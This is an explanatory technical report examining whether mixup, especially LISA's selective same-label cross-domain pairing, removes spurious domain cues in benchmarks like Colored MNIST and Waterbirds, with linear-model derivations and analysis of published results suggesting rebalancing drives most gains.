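# Mixup and Domain Generalisation: Whether Mixing Training Examples Averages Out Spurious Domain Cues

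## Domains, spurious cues and the mixup recipe

Mixup is a method for training machine-learning models on blended data. It adds two photographs together pixel by pixel, in some proportion, and combines their labels in the same proportion. Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on data from a few sources (three hospitals, say) so that it also works on data from a new source. Researchers have applied mixup to this problem since about 2020, and in 2022 several of them gave a specific reason why it should help. If the two photographs show the same kind of thing but come from different sources, the blend might keep what they share and average out the features specific to each source. Mixup does often improve scores, but it is much less clear whether it does so for this reason.

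### Why ordinary training picks up the colour

The difficulty is easiest to see in Colored MNIST, a toy dataset from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). MNIST is a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Colored MNIST splits them into two classes, digits 0 to 4 (class 0) and digits 5 to 9 (class 1), and tints each digit green or red. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a variant in which 80% of class 0 training images are green and 80% of class 1 training images are red. The test set reverses this pattern, with 90% of class 0 images red and 90% of class 1 images green.

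A person would ignore the colour, but a model trained in the ordinary way relies on it because it predicts the training labels better than shape does. The dataset contains deliberate label noise, with 25% of the labels flipped at random, so a model that recognises every digit perfectly matches the label only 75% of the time. A model that uses only colour matches it 80% of the time. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the model's average loss over the training examples, which favours colour. Even for a model that uses both features, the most accurate rule is to follow colour when the two disagree, because colour is right and shape wrong on 20% of the training images (0.8 × 0.25), while shape is right and colour wrong on 15% (0.75 × 0.2).

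At test time that rule is right one time in ten. Real networks do only a little better. The ERM model of Yao and colleagues classified 27.8% of the test images correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The original version of the dataset has two training sets, in which colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time. On that version, ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. The same procedure on greyscale copies scored about 73% on both, close to the 75% ceiling. This shows that the shapes were learnable, but colour predicted the training labels more accurately.

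### Domains, groups and two kinds of shift

A *domain* is a source or condition from which some of the data come, such as one hospital, one image style or one background. A *domain cue* is a feature of the input that reveals the domain but is not part of what the label means. A *spurious correlation* is an association between a domain cue and the label that holds in training but can fail at test time.

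In the Colored MNIST of Yao and colleagues, the two domains are the two colours. *Invariant Risk Minimization* instead defines a domain as a whole training set with its own strength of colour-label correlation, and each one contains both colours. The difference matters for mixup because blending examples from two different domains guarantees two different colours only under the first definition.

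Waterbirds, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), sets the same trap with photographs. Its makers pasted pictures of birds onto landscapes from a separate collection, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training images divide like this:

| | Land background | Water background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

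Each cell of the table is a *group*, one combination of label and domain. Sorting the birds by background alone would get 95% of these images right but every image in the two small groups wrong. Average accuracy hides this failure, so researchers compute accuracy for each group and report the lowest figure, the *worst-group accuracy*. Yao and colleagues measured ERM's average accuracy on Waterbirds at 97.0% and its worst-group accuracy at 63.7%. On Colored MNIST, its worst-group accuracy was 0.0%.

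The Waterbirds test set has 5,794 images and, as *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) points out, a different degree of imbalance from the training set, but it has no new backgrounds. This is an example of *subpopulation shift*, in which training covers every test domain but in different proportions. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks built around realistic changes in data, distinguishes this from *domain shift*, in which the test domains are absent from training. In its Camelyon17 task, for example, the training data come from some hospitals and the test data from another. The aim is usually to keep the highest error over the domains low under subpopulation shift, and the average error on the new data low under domain shift.

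Colored MNIST, as Yao and colleagues set it up, is also a subpopulation shift. Good results on it show that a model has stopped relying on whether a digit is green or red, but not how it would handle a colour absent from training, such as blue.

### Blending two examples by hand

The recipe itself comes from Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*. Take two training examples, with inputs x₁ and x₂ and labels y₁ and y₂, and a number λ between 0 and 1, the *mixing weight*. The new training example is

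x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

The second line only makes sense if the labels are vectors. A *one-hot* label has one slot per class, with a 1 in the correct class's slot and 0 everywhere else, so class 0 is [1, 0] and class 1 is [0, 1].

For example, mixup with λ = 0.7 can blend a green 3 with a red 7. Each pixel is a (red, green, blue) triple on a scale from 0 to 1, and the background is black. Where the two digits overlap, the result is 0.7 × (0, 1, 0) + 0.3 × (1, 0, 0) = (0.3, 0.7, 0), a yellowish green. Where only the 3 has ink, the pixel is a dimmer green, (0, 0.7, 0). Where only the 7 has ink, it is a faint red, (0.3, 0, 0). The picture looks like a double exposure. Its label is 0.7 × [1, 0] + 0.3 × [0, 1] = [0.7, 0.3], and the usual classification loss for this image is lowest when the model gives class 0 a probability of 0.7.

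The blend is 70% green and 70% class 0. Colour and label changed together, so a model could still get the answer from the colour alone. If we replace the red 7 with a red 2, which also belongs to class 0, the colours mix exactly as before but the label stays at [1, 0]. An image that is 30% red now counts fully as class 0. The hope behind the later work is based on this difference.

The mixing weight is random. Zhang and colleagues draw it from a Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters. When both parameters equal the same number α, the distribution is symmetric around 0.5, and α controls how thorough the blending is. As α approaches 0, nearly every draw lands next to 0 or 1, the "blend" is almost one of the originals, and mixup turns back into ERM. At α = 1 every value of λ is equally likely. Beta(2, 2), the choice in several of the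 cross-domain studies, favours the middle:

- Its mean is 0.5.
- Its variance is (2 × 2) / (4² × 5) = 0.05, which makes the standard deviation about 0.22.
- About 69% of draws fall between 0.25 and 0.75.

So even with Beta(2, 2), an exact half-and-half blend is rare. If the colours of a green and a red digit average out, they do so over many draws rather than in any single picture.

### From one dataset to several domains

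Zhang and colleagues designed mixup without domains in mind. They wanted a model's predictions to change in a straight line from one training example to the next, because this is about the simplest way to behave between examples and should make predictions there less erratic. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, mixup cut one network's test error from 5.6% to 4.2%.

The original mixup paper also reports an experiment that blended only images of the same class. With the better of two settings for each method, test error on CIFAR-10 was 5.18% for ERM, 4.24% for full mixup and 5.23% for same-class blending, so same-class blending gave no improvement over ERM. This fits poorly with later work, but it doesn't refute the claim that blending cancels domain cues, because CIFAR-10 has no marked domains. It does suggest that if same-label blending helps when there are several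 domains, it works through a different effect from the one that made mixup popular.

Mixup was first used across domains in domain adaptation, an easier problem in which unlabelled examples from the test domain are available during training. In *Adversarial Domain Adaptation with Domain Mixup*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) blended labelled images from the training domain with unlabelled ones from the test domain, drawing λ from Beta(2, 2). They gave each blend a soft *domain* label equal to λ. A second network, the discriminator, learned to estimate where an image lay between the two domains, while the main network learned features that hid the difference. The stated purpose was to fill the space between the domains with intermediate cases. The blends used to train the discriminator still contain domain information, and λ measures how much.

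Yan, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Improve Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Mixup Training*, also gave their blends class labels. They used the current model's guesses as labels for the test-domain images, then mixed images and labels across the two domains so that predictions would change linearly from one to the other. They also mixed within each domain. On a transfer between two photograph datasets, adversarial training alone reached 63.4% accuracy. Mixing within domains raised this to 75.7%, then mixing across domains raised it to 79.2%, and a further constraint on the blended features raised it to 81.6%. On these numbers, most of the improvement came from mixing within domains, though the order in which they added the parts could affect the split.

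Later in 2020, Wang, Li and Kot extended the idea to domain generalisation proper, where the test domain is unseen during training. In *Heterogeneous Domain Generalization via Domain Mixup* (2020), they trained on six image datasets and used the resulting features to classify images from four others. Average accuracy was 40.3% with plain joint training, 43.0% when they blended pairs from any of the six datasets, and 44.3% when they blended all six at once. No two of the datasets share a class, so no same-label pair can come from different domains. The gain therefore did not come from cancelling a domain cue between two examples of one class.

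Yao and colleagues made the claim explicit in 2022 with a method called LISA. It is a form of *selective mixup*, which blends only pairs that meet a rule about their labels or domains, whereas the original recipe used *random-pair mixup*. One of LISA's two rules pairs examples with the same label from different domains (*same-label, cross-domain mixing*), and the other pairs examples with different labels from the same domain (*same-domain, cross-label mixing*). Yao and colleagues attributed the method's gains to cancelling out spurious correlations, and not only to the extra blended data. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote in *C-Mixup*, a follow-up on predicting continuous quantities, that mixing examples with close labels can "average out domain-changeable correlations" and leave predictions based on the causal features.

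Lu, Wang and colleagues soon took up the idea in *Towards Optimization and Model Selection for Domain Generalization* (2022), blending same-class images across domains partly to reduce what they called redundant domain information. *FIXED* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which shares three authors with that paper, also criticised the original recipe. It argued that random-pair mixup cannot separate domain features from class features and so increases the variety of both.

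### The claim and what it assumes

The thesis is that blending two examples with the same label but from different domains preserves the label while mixing the domain cues, so the mixture no longer points to one label. Over many such blends, the cue stops predicting the label, and the model can no longer lower its loss by relying on it. The result is an *invariant predictor*, a model whose relation between input and predicted label stays the same across domains. Such a model should also work in a domain it never saw.

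It is an attractive argument, and for coloured digits it is nearly obvious. It also needs four things to be true at once.

1. Suitable pairs exist. Every class has to turn up in more than one domain, and preferably not just barely. Waterbirds offers 56 × 1,057 = 59,192 pairs of a waterbird on land with a waterbird on water, which sounds like plenty until one remembers that the land side of all of them comes from the same 56 pictures.

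2. The cue can be blended. Red and green average to a colour in between. A forest laid over a lake gives a picture with a faint forest and a faint lake in it, and a network may be able to read both. Some variants therefore swap patches of the images (CutMix) or blend the network's internal features.

3. The mixing itself does the work. A rule for choosing pairs also changes how often each group appears in training. If every waterbird blend takes one image from land and one from water, the 56 images suddenly count as much as the 1,057. Plain *resampling*, which means drawing training examples so that groups appear in chosen proportions, would do the same without blending anything. And mixup tends to help ordinary image classifiers anyway, with no domains in sight.

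4. The benefit reaches new domains. Making a model indifferent between green and red is no guarantee about blue, or about a hospital whose scanner differs in some way that none of the training hospitals showed. Trouble can start closer to home than that. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) put LISA through a version of Colored MNIST in which the images *within* a group had shifted, its performance dropped substantially, although the test involved no new combination of label and colour.

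## Which pairs cancel a domain cue: the argument in a linear model

Whether a blend keeps the label and loses the colour depends on which two images go into it. Yao and colleagues built LISA around this choice and worked out its effect in a linear model trained with squared loss. In that setting, a few lines of algebra give the exact weight that training puts on the domain cue. The algebra supports their choice of pairs and suggests that this choice removes the cue, while blending contributes little and can even hinder the removal.

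### LISA's two pairing rules

When mixing combines examples with the same label from different domains, like the earlier green 3 and red 2, the colour varies while the label stays the same. Yao and colleagues expect this to remove the spurious correlation when the two domains relate differently to the label, as green and red do in Colored MNIST.

Same-domain, cross-label mixing instead keeps the domain fixed and varies the label. Blends of a green 3 and a green 7 are all green, but their labels move from class 0 to class 1 as λ changes. A model that used only colour would make the same prediction for all these blends, and it would be wrong about most of them.

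LISA adds no penalty to the loss and leaves the network as it is. Each training step goes like this:

1. Draw one mixing weight λ from a Beta distribution. The experiments use Beta(2, 2).
2. Draw a batch of training examples.
3. Pick one of the rules at random for the whole batch: same-label, cross-domain with probability p_sel, and same-domain, cross-label otherwise.
4. For each example in the batch, draw a random partner that satisfies the rule.
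5. Blend the inputs and the labels of each pair with weight λ, and update the model on the blends alone.

Yao and colleagues tuned p_sel by cross-validation and chose 0.5 for Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender. They used 1, which means only same-label pairs, for all five of their datasets with unseen test domains and for CivilComments, a toxic comment classification dataset whose domains are eight demographic identities. They recommend favouring same-label pairs when there are many domains or the spurious correlation is weak, and same-domain pairs when the domain predicts the label almost perfectly.

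In the subpopulation-shift experiments, the training procedure draws a separate batch from each group, so even before mixing, the 56 waterbirds on land appear as often as the 3,498 landbirds on land. On three of the datasets with unseen domains, including the Camelyon17 hospital data, Yao and colleagues dropped the domain condition and paired any two examples with the same label, because this worked best. They point out that hospital and label are almost unrelated in Camelyon17. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.0004 for Camelyon17 and 0.87 for Waterbirds. Same-label mixing therefore can't help on Camelyon17 by breaking a correlation between hospital and label.

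### Why random pairs change nothing in least squares

Suppose the model predicts the label as an intercept plus a weighted sum of the input features, and training minimises the squared error. The best weights, or slope, are then

b = Var(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y)

where Var(x) is the matrix of variances and covariances of the features, and Cov(x, y) lists each feature's covariance with the label. To find out what a mixup scheme does to a linear model, it is enough to work out what it does to these two quantities.

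Random-pair mixup draws its two examples independently. Since λ and 1 − λ add up to 1, we can subtract the average input from both sides of the recipe:

x̃ − E[x] = λ(x₁ − E[x]) + (1 − λ)(x₂ − E[x])

The label obeys the same equation. Now multiply the two equations together and take the average. The products that combine the input of one example with the label of the other average to zero, because the examples are independent. What remains is

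Cov(x̃, ỹ) = c · Cov(x, y), with c = E[λ²] + E[(1 − λ)²]

and, by the same steps, Var(x̃) = c · Var(x). For Beta(2, 2), E[λ²] is the variance plus the squared mean, 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.3, so c = 0.6. Both quantities shrink by 40%, and the factor cancels when we divide one by the other. The slope is exactly ERM's slope, colour included. Yao and colleagues go through this derivation in their appendix and conclude that random-pair mixup has the same worst-group error as ERM in their model.

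*On Mixup Regularization* (2020) proved a version for finite data. On any training set, the linear model with an intercept that minimises the mixup loss is the ordinary least-squares solution. The intercept is needed because blending pulls the data towards their average, which would tilt a line forced through the origin.

The result also depends on the model being linear in its input. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a counterexample with the model b + wx² and the data points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). ERM fits all three perfectly with b = 0 and w = 1. But an equal blend of the two outer points has x = 0 and label 1, while the fitted curve gives 0 there, so mixup fits a different curve. The same paper gives a counterexample for logistic loss, under which mixing random pairs can change how much a model relies on a spurious cue.

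*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) finds a similar limit slightly beyond the plain linear case, in a model whose weight on each feature is the product of two trained parameters. This is a very small two-layer network. The paper compares how different training objectives suppress a shortcut feature. Several objectives add a penalty that grows with the differences between domains, but Mixup only changes the averages of x² and xy already in the loss, so it does not consistently push the shortcut's weight down.

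### What the pairing rules do to the slope

Yao and colleagues study the simplest case with a spurious cue: labels 0 and 1, domains red and green, and so four groups. The inputs in each group form a Gaussian cloud, and all four clouds have the same covariance matrix Σ. Three differences between averages describe the whole arrangement:

- Δ runs from the centre of class 0 to the centre of class 1 within one colour. The model assumes it is the same for both colours.
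- Δ₀ runs from the red centre to the green centre within one class.
- Δ̃ runs from the average of all class 0 training examples to the average of all class 1 training examples, with the colours in their training proportions.

Suppose classes and colours are both split evenly, and the rare groups are red class 0 and green class 1, each a fraction α of the data. Then Δ̃ = Δ − (1 − 4α)Δ₀. ERM's covariance between input and label is ¼Δ̃, so it includes a nonzero multiple of the colour difference Δ₀ unless α = ¼, when all four groups are the same size.

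In same-label, cross-domain mixing, a class 1 blend has its centre at λ times the green class 1 centre plus 1 − λ times the red one. Averaged over λ, this is the midpoint between the two. The midpoint for class 0 lies exactly Δ away, since Δ is the same for both colours. So

Cov(x̃, ỹ) = ¼Δ

Var(x̃) = 2E[λ²]Σ + Var(λ)Δ₀Δ₀ᵀ + ¼ΔΔᵀ

The variance has three parts. The Σ term is the spread within a group, which shrinks because each blend averages two independent draws. The Δ₀Δ₀ᵀ term is variation along the colour direction and comes only from the randomness of λ. The ΔΔᵀ term is variation between the classes.

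In same-domain, cross-label mixing, the blended label is λ itself (with the class 1 example first), and the centre of the blend moves along Δ as λ changes. The colour stays put within a pair and varies from one pair to the next. This swaps two of the coefficients:

Cov(x̃, ỹ) = Var(λ)Δ

Var(x̃) = 2E[λ²]Σ + ¼Δ₀Δ₀ᵀ + Var(λ)ΔΔᵀ

In both cases Cov(x̃, ỹ) points along Δ, with no trace of the colour difference. That is the result the thesis needs. But resampling achieves it too. Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, derived the matching formulas for training on equal numbers from each group with no blending at all:

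Cov(x, y) = ¼Δ

Var(x) = Σ + ¼Δ₀Δ₀ᵀ + ¼ΔΔᵀ

With unlimited data, giving the rare groups a larger weight in the loss (*upweighting*) leads to the same solution as cutting every group down to the size of the smallest (*downsampling*). This holds for any loss and any data distribution.

Suppose LISA uses each rule half the time (p_sel = 0.5), as it did on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA. The covariance and variance of its training data are then the averages of those for the two rules. Since E[λ²] = Var(λ) + ¼, both averages equal 2E[λ²] times the balanced values, and this factor cancels in the slope, just as c did for random pairs. With squared loss, a linear model and unlimited data, LISA therefore learns the same model as balanced sampling for any symmetric distribution of λ. A deep network trained on a few thousand photographs could behave differently.

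### A worked example

A numerical example, made up for this report, illustrates this. The label y is +1 or −1, equally often. The model's two features are a shape measurement s = y + noise, where the noise has variance 1, and a colour a = ±1, which agrees with y in 80% of the training data. The mixing weight comes from Beta(2, 2).

For ERM we need five numbers. Var(s) = 2 and Var(a) = 1. The covariance of s with y is 1, and those of a with y and of s with a are both 0.6 (that is, 0.8 − 0.2). The best weights solve

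2w_s + 0.6w_a = 1

0.6w_s + w_a = 0.6

which gives w_s = 0.390 and w_a = 0.366. Repeating the calculation for other ways of choosing the training data gives this table:

| Training data | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Accuracy when colour misleads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 0.390 | 0.366 | 52% |
| Random pairs | 0.390 | 0.366 | 52% |
| Different colours, any labels | 0.390 | 0.366 | 52% |
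| Same label, any colours | 0.462 | 0.434 | 52% |
| Same label, same colour | 0.516 | 0.290 | 67% |
| Same label, different colours | 0.625 | 0 | 84% |
| Same colour, different labels | 0.250 | 0 | 84% |
| Balanced groups, no blending | 0.500 | 0 | 84% |

When colour disagrees with the label, the ERM model does little better than chance. For a class +1 example with the wrong colour, its score is 0.390 × (1 + noise) − 0.366, which is positive 52% of the time. When colour agrees with the label, the model is right 97% of the time, so its average training accuracy is about 88%. A model with no weight on colour is right 84% of the time regardless of colour, so removing the cue lowers average training accuracy by about four points. If colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time at test, as in the Colored MNIST test set, the ERM model's accuracy would fall to 57%, while the model with no weight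 on colour would stay at 84%.

The colour weight falls to zero only when the two mixed images share a label and differ in colour, or share a colour and differ in label. If they differ in colour but their labels are unrestricted, colour and label still move together, as they did in the blend of a green 3 and a red 7. If two class +1 images can have any colour, most pairs have the usual colour, so colour stays correlated with label in the blends. The weights in that row are larger than ERM's but in the same ratio, so the model classifies every example as ERM does.

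In the row for pairs with the same label and the same colour, the weight on colour drops even though no colours mix, which is a bit surprising. This happens because blending two examples from one group averages out some of the noise in the shape measurement, making shape look more reliable in training than it will be at test. Colour stays exactly as predictive as it was and keeps a good part of its weight.

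In same-label, cross-domain mixing, the pairing rule gives every blend one parent of each colour, whatever its label, which reduces the covariance between colour and label from 0.6 to 0. Blending reduces the variance of colour from 1 to 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. The colour weight is zero even in the last row of the table, where the covariance is 0 but the variance is still 1.

Blending changes the weight on shape. With both colours balanced, that weight is the label variance divided by the sum of the label variance and the noise variance. Without blending, it is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Same-label blends keep the full label variance and cut the noise variance to 0.6, which gives 1/1.6 = 0.625. Same-colour blends also cut the label variance to 0.2, which gives 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The three models' scores differ in size but not in sign, so they classify every example identically.

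### When the cue leaks into the true feature

So far shape and colour have been separate measurements, but a network's internal features rarely isolate a single cue. A feature that responds to a duck's outline may also respond to the water around it.

To model this, let the shape measurement include some colour, s = y + 0.5a + noise, and let the model's second input be a noisy measurement of colour, t = a + noise, where both noise terms have variance 1. Colour now cancels out of the prediction only if the model puts a weight of −0.5 on t for every 1 on s. Setting the weight on t to zero no longer works, because s also contains colour.

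Training moves towards this solution only if colour causes errors. In balanced data, colour varies a lot within each class, so leaving it in the score adds a lot of error, and the least-squares fit subtracts some of it. Same-label, cross-domain blending cuts the variance of colour to a fifth but reduces the noise only to 0.6 of its original size. Colour left in the score then adds less error relative to the noise, so the fit subtracts less of it. Shrinking the colour variation was supposed to help, but it removes part of the evidence that colour is irrelevant.

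The table below gives the effect of colour on the score as a fraction of the effect of the label, with the training correlation at 80% as before.

| Training data | Weight on t per unit of weight on s | Effect of colour relative to label | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 0.14 | 0.64 | 64% |
| Same label, different colours, λ always ½ | 0 | 0.50 | 69% |
| Same label, different colours, Beta(2, 2) | −0.13 | 0.38 | 73% |
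| Balanced groups, no blending | −0.25 | 0.25 | 77% |
| Same colour, different labels, Beta(2, 2) | −0.31 | 0.19 | 78% |
| Colour ignored completely | −0.50 | 0 | 81% |

The second row shows the most thorough averaging possible. With λ fixed at ½, every blend has the same mixture of red and green, so colour never varies and the model doesn't learn to subtract it. The model keeps all the colour in s and does worse than with Beta(2, 2), which does worse than no blending. Same-colour, cross-label pairs do better than all three because they leave colour at its full variance while shrinking the noise. That ordering fits Yao and colleagues' finding that the same-domain rule did slightly better than the same-label rule on their image datasets with strong spurious correlations, although a linear toy model can't establish that this is the reason.

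The general formula behaves the same way. Welfert and colleagues write the slope for same-label, cross-domain mixing as a multiple of Σ⁻¹Δ − kΣ⁻¹Δ₀, where

k = Var(λ)Δ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹Δ / (2E[λ²] + Var(λ)Δ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹Δ₀)

The second term is the correction for leaked colour. If λ is constant, Var(λ) is zero and so is the correction. If λ is always 0 or 1, there is no blending, and k equals its value under balanced sampling. Cancelling the colour completely requires k = Δ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹Δ / Δ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹Δ₀, which training approaches only as the variation in colour becomes very large compared with the noise. Balanced sampling therefore also falls short of full invariance, but by less.

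Leakage can even make same-label mixing worse than ERM. This happens when the leak's sign is reversed, so that s = y − 0.5a + noise. In the training data, the usual colour then hides part of the class difference in s, and ERM puts a positive weight on t that happens to cancel most of the leak. ERM's worst-group accuracy is 75%, against 73% for same-label, cross-domain mixing. Balanced sampling and the same-domain rule still do better than ERM, at 77% and 78%. The cancellation depends on a moderate correlation, and ERM's worst-group accuracy falls to about 41% as the rare groups shrink towards zero.

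### LISA's theorem and its assumptions

In their Theorem 1, Yao and colleagues proved that LISA has a lower worst-group error than both ERM and random-pair mixup under subpopulation shift, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the training set grows. The result holds for any p_sel, because the proof covers each pairing rule separately. (A companion theorem extends the comparison to a domain absent from training, with further assumptions about where that domain lies.) Each assumption has a job:

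- The groups are Gaussian. This turns a slope and an intercept into exact error rates. The slopes themselves depend only on averages and covariances, so they would be the same for other distributions.
- All groups have the same covariance Σ. Within each domain, the best classifier is then linear with slope Σ⁻¹Δ. If the covariances differed, the best boundary would generally be curved, or differ from domain to domain.
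- The class difference Δ is the same in every domain. This is the assumption that gives the model something invariant to learn. It also guarantees that averaging across domains preserves the class difference. If waterbirds differed from landbirds in one way on land and in another on water, the blends would average the two, and the result might suit neither.
- The rare groups each make up less than a quarter of the data, with classes and domains evenly split. This creates the spurious correlation. With four equal groups, ERM already has nothing to unlearn.
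- The loss is squared error. This gives the slopes a closed form. It also makes random-pair mixup identical to ERM, so beating mixup is no harder than beating ERM and isn't a separate finding.

Yao and colleagues call Σ⁻¹Δ the slope of the invariant prediction rule. It is the best slope within each domain, but the best threshold may differ between domains, and a single classifier for all of them has only one threshold. In the leakage example, Σ⁻¹Δ puts weight on s and none on t, which corresponds to the 69% row of the table. A method can move closer to this slope and still lose worst-group accuracy.

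Two more conditions restrict the theorem further than the list suggests. The first is that ξ, the correlation between Δ and Δ̃ measured relative to Σ, must be smaller than both ‖Δ‖/‖Δ̃‖ and ‖Δ̃‖/‖Δ‖, by a margin that grows with α. Yao and colleagues interpret a small ξ as a strong spurious correlation. But if the cue is separate from the true feature, so that Δ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹Δ = 0, then ξ equals ‖Δ‖/‖Δ̃‖ and the condition fails. The theorem therefore excludes the case closest to the coloured-digit intuition. It applies when colour overlaps with the true feature in the direction that hides part of the class difference in training.

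Welfert and colleagues cover the missing case. Assuming that Δ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹Δ = 0, they prove that ERM has a strictly higher worst-group error than same-label, cross-domain mixing. They also prove that downsampling, upweighting and mixing all have the same worst-group error, Φ(−‖Δ‖/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Mixing across domains therefore gains nothing over rebalancing in this setting, even though the setting provides the clearest argument for mixing.

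The other condition limits how far apart the classes can be. For λ between 0 and 1 it reduces to

‖Δ̃‖² + ‖Δ̃‖‖Δ‖ ≤ 4E[λ²]

With Beta(2, 2) the right-hand side is 1.2. If Δ and Δ̃ have the same length, that length can be at most about 0.77 standard deviations. Even at that length, a classifier with the ideal slope and threshold would get 35% of examples wrong, so the features would be too weak for a practical bird classifier. For the same-label rule alone, the proof works with a looser limit of 12 instead of 1.2. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The first leakage example violates both conditions, even with the looser limit, and same-label mixing still raises worst-group accuracy from 64% to 73%. The theorem therefore shows that LISA wins on some problems, but gives little indication of how common they are.

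Finally, the sampling error is of order (p log n)/n + p/(αn), where n is the number of training examples, p is the number of features, and αn is the number of examples in a rare group. Waterbirds has only 56 waterbirds on land, while ResNet-50, the network that Yao and colleagues trained on it, passes 2,048 features to its last layer, so the second term is far larger than any difference between the methods. Welfert and colleagues list a bound for upweighting that depends on the total number of examples, through p/n, and one for downsampling that depends on the size of the smallest group. In their Gaussian simulations, though, the fitted weights of all the methods converged at similar rates, so they suspect that a tighter analysis is possible.

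## Is it the mixing or the rebalancing that helps?

LISA learned the same classifier as balanced sampling in the linear model. A deep network might still gain something from the blending, but we can only find out how much by experiment. Yao and colleagues ran several controls and concluded that LISA works by cancelling spurious correlations. Two years later, another group added a missing control and found that the blending contributed nothing on some of the same datasets.

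### LISA against its own controls

Yao and colleagues compared LISA with random-pair mixup and with *within-group mixup*, which blends two examples that share both label and domain. Within-group mixup can't average out a domain cue, because both examples carry the same one. They also combined each of these methods with upweighting of the rare groups. The worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs, were:

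| Training method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 0.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
| Random-pair mixup | 3.1% | 56.2% | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| Within-group mixup | 24.0% | 68.0% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| Upweighting, no blending | 66.0% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
| Random-pair mixup + upweighting | 71.8% | 85.6% | 88.0% | 66.1% |
| Within-group mixup + upweighting | 71.6% | 87.1% | 87.8% | 69.3% |
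| LISA | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

Because random-pair and within-group mixup also blend examples, Yao and colleagues attribute LISA's advantage over them to its choice of pairs, which they say cancels the spurious correlation. On the three image datasets, random-pair mixup barely improves on ERM or does worse. Within-group mixup does better but remains far behind LISA. Upweighting helps both methods a great deal, but LISA still beats them on all four datasets.

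Although within-group mixup doesn't mix colours, its 24.0% on Colored MNIST is consistent with the linear model, where the weight on colour also fell when both examples came from one group.

Comparing LISA with the methods that lack upweighting is not quite fair, because LISA's separate batches for each group already rebalance the data. The informative comparisons are with the upweighted rows. Taking those in order splits LISA's improvement over ERM into three steps, in percentage points:

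| Step | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upweight the rare groups | +66.0 | +24.3 | +35.5 | +13.2 |
| Also blend within groups | +5.6 | −0.9 | +4.5 | +0.1 |
| Switch to LISA's pairs | +1.7 | +2.1 | +1.5 | +3.3 |

Upweighting alone accounts for 80% to 95% of the improvement. Switching to LISA's pairs adds another 1.5 to 3.3 points. This gain is small, but it is positive on all four datasets and larger than the variation between runs, where the standard deviation was about one point or less for both methods. This is some evidence that the pairs matter.

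The order in which mixing and rebalancing are added affects how much of the gain is attributed to each, especially on CivilComments. There, within-group mixup without upweighting raised accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2%. Upweighting without mixup raised it by the same amount, and combining the two added almost nothing, so the 13-point gain could be attributed to either.

CivilComments also provides the cleanest evidence for cancellation in these results. It is the only one of the four datasets on which LISA used only same-label pairs, which are meant to average out domain cues, and the last step was largest there. If the result held elsewhere, it would be a good argument for the thesis.

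### Balanced data and tests of invariance

Yao and colleagues also trained on versions of the three image datasets with equal numbers of examples in every group, so that domain and label were no longer correlated. They don't state whether the resulting figures are average or worst-group accuracies.

| Training method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 73.7% | 88.1% | 86.1% |
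| Random-pair mixup | 74.3% | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| LISA | 73.2% | 87.1% | 87.2% |

LISA's large advantage disappears, and random-pair mixup comes first on all three. Yao and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, because LISA should help here too if it worked simply by adding blended data. That is a reasonable argument against data augmentation as the main cause. But it doesn't distinguish cancellation from rebalancing, because rebalancing also wouldn't help when the groups are already equal.

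They also tested whether the trained models' raw outputs depended on the domain, by fitting a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict each example's domain from those outputs. If the outputs don't depend on the domain, the predictions should be poor. On Colored MNIST, where chance is 50%, the predictions were right 82.9% of the time for ERM, 92.3% for random-pair mixup and 58.4% for LISA. On Waterbirds the figures were 95.0%, 94.5% and 90.3%.

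The Waterbirds figures are hard to interpret because the type of bird usually predicts the background. In the training set, 4,555 of the 4,795 images (94.99%) show a bird on its usual background, and ERM's score is also 94.99%. If the data for this test had the same proportions, a model that recognised every bird and ignored the background would also score about 95%. LISA's lower score could then come from misclassifying birds.

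A second measure avoids this problem by comparing outputs only among examples with the same label. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output distributions of different domains, which is zero when the distributions are identical. On Colored MNIST it was 6.29 for ERM and 0.57 for LISA, and on Waterbirds it was 1.89 for ERM and 0.13 for LISA. This is better evidence that LISA's outputs depend less on the domain.

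A third measure, the variance of the loss across domains, is less trustworthy. Random-pair mixup cut it by 98% on Colored MNIST, from 12.05 to 0.28, even though its worst-group accuracy was 3.1%. The variance probably fell because mixup makes models less confident, and a less confident model has a smaller loss when it is wrong. LISA cut the variance to 0.0012, but lower confidence may also explain part of that reduction.

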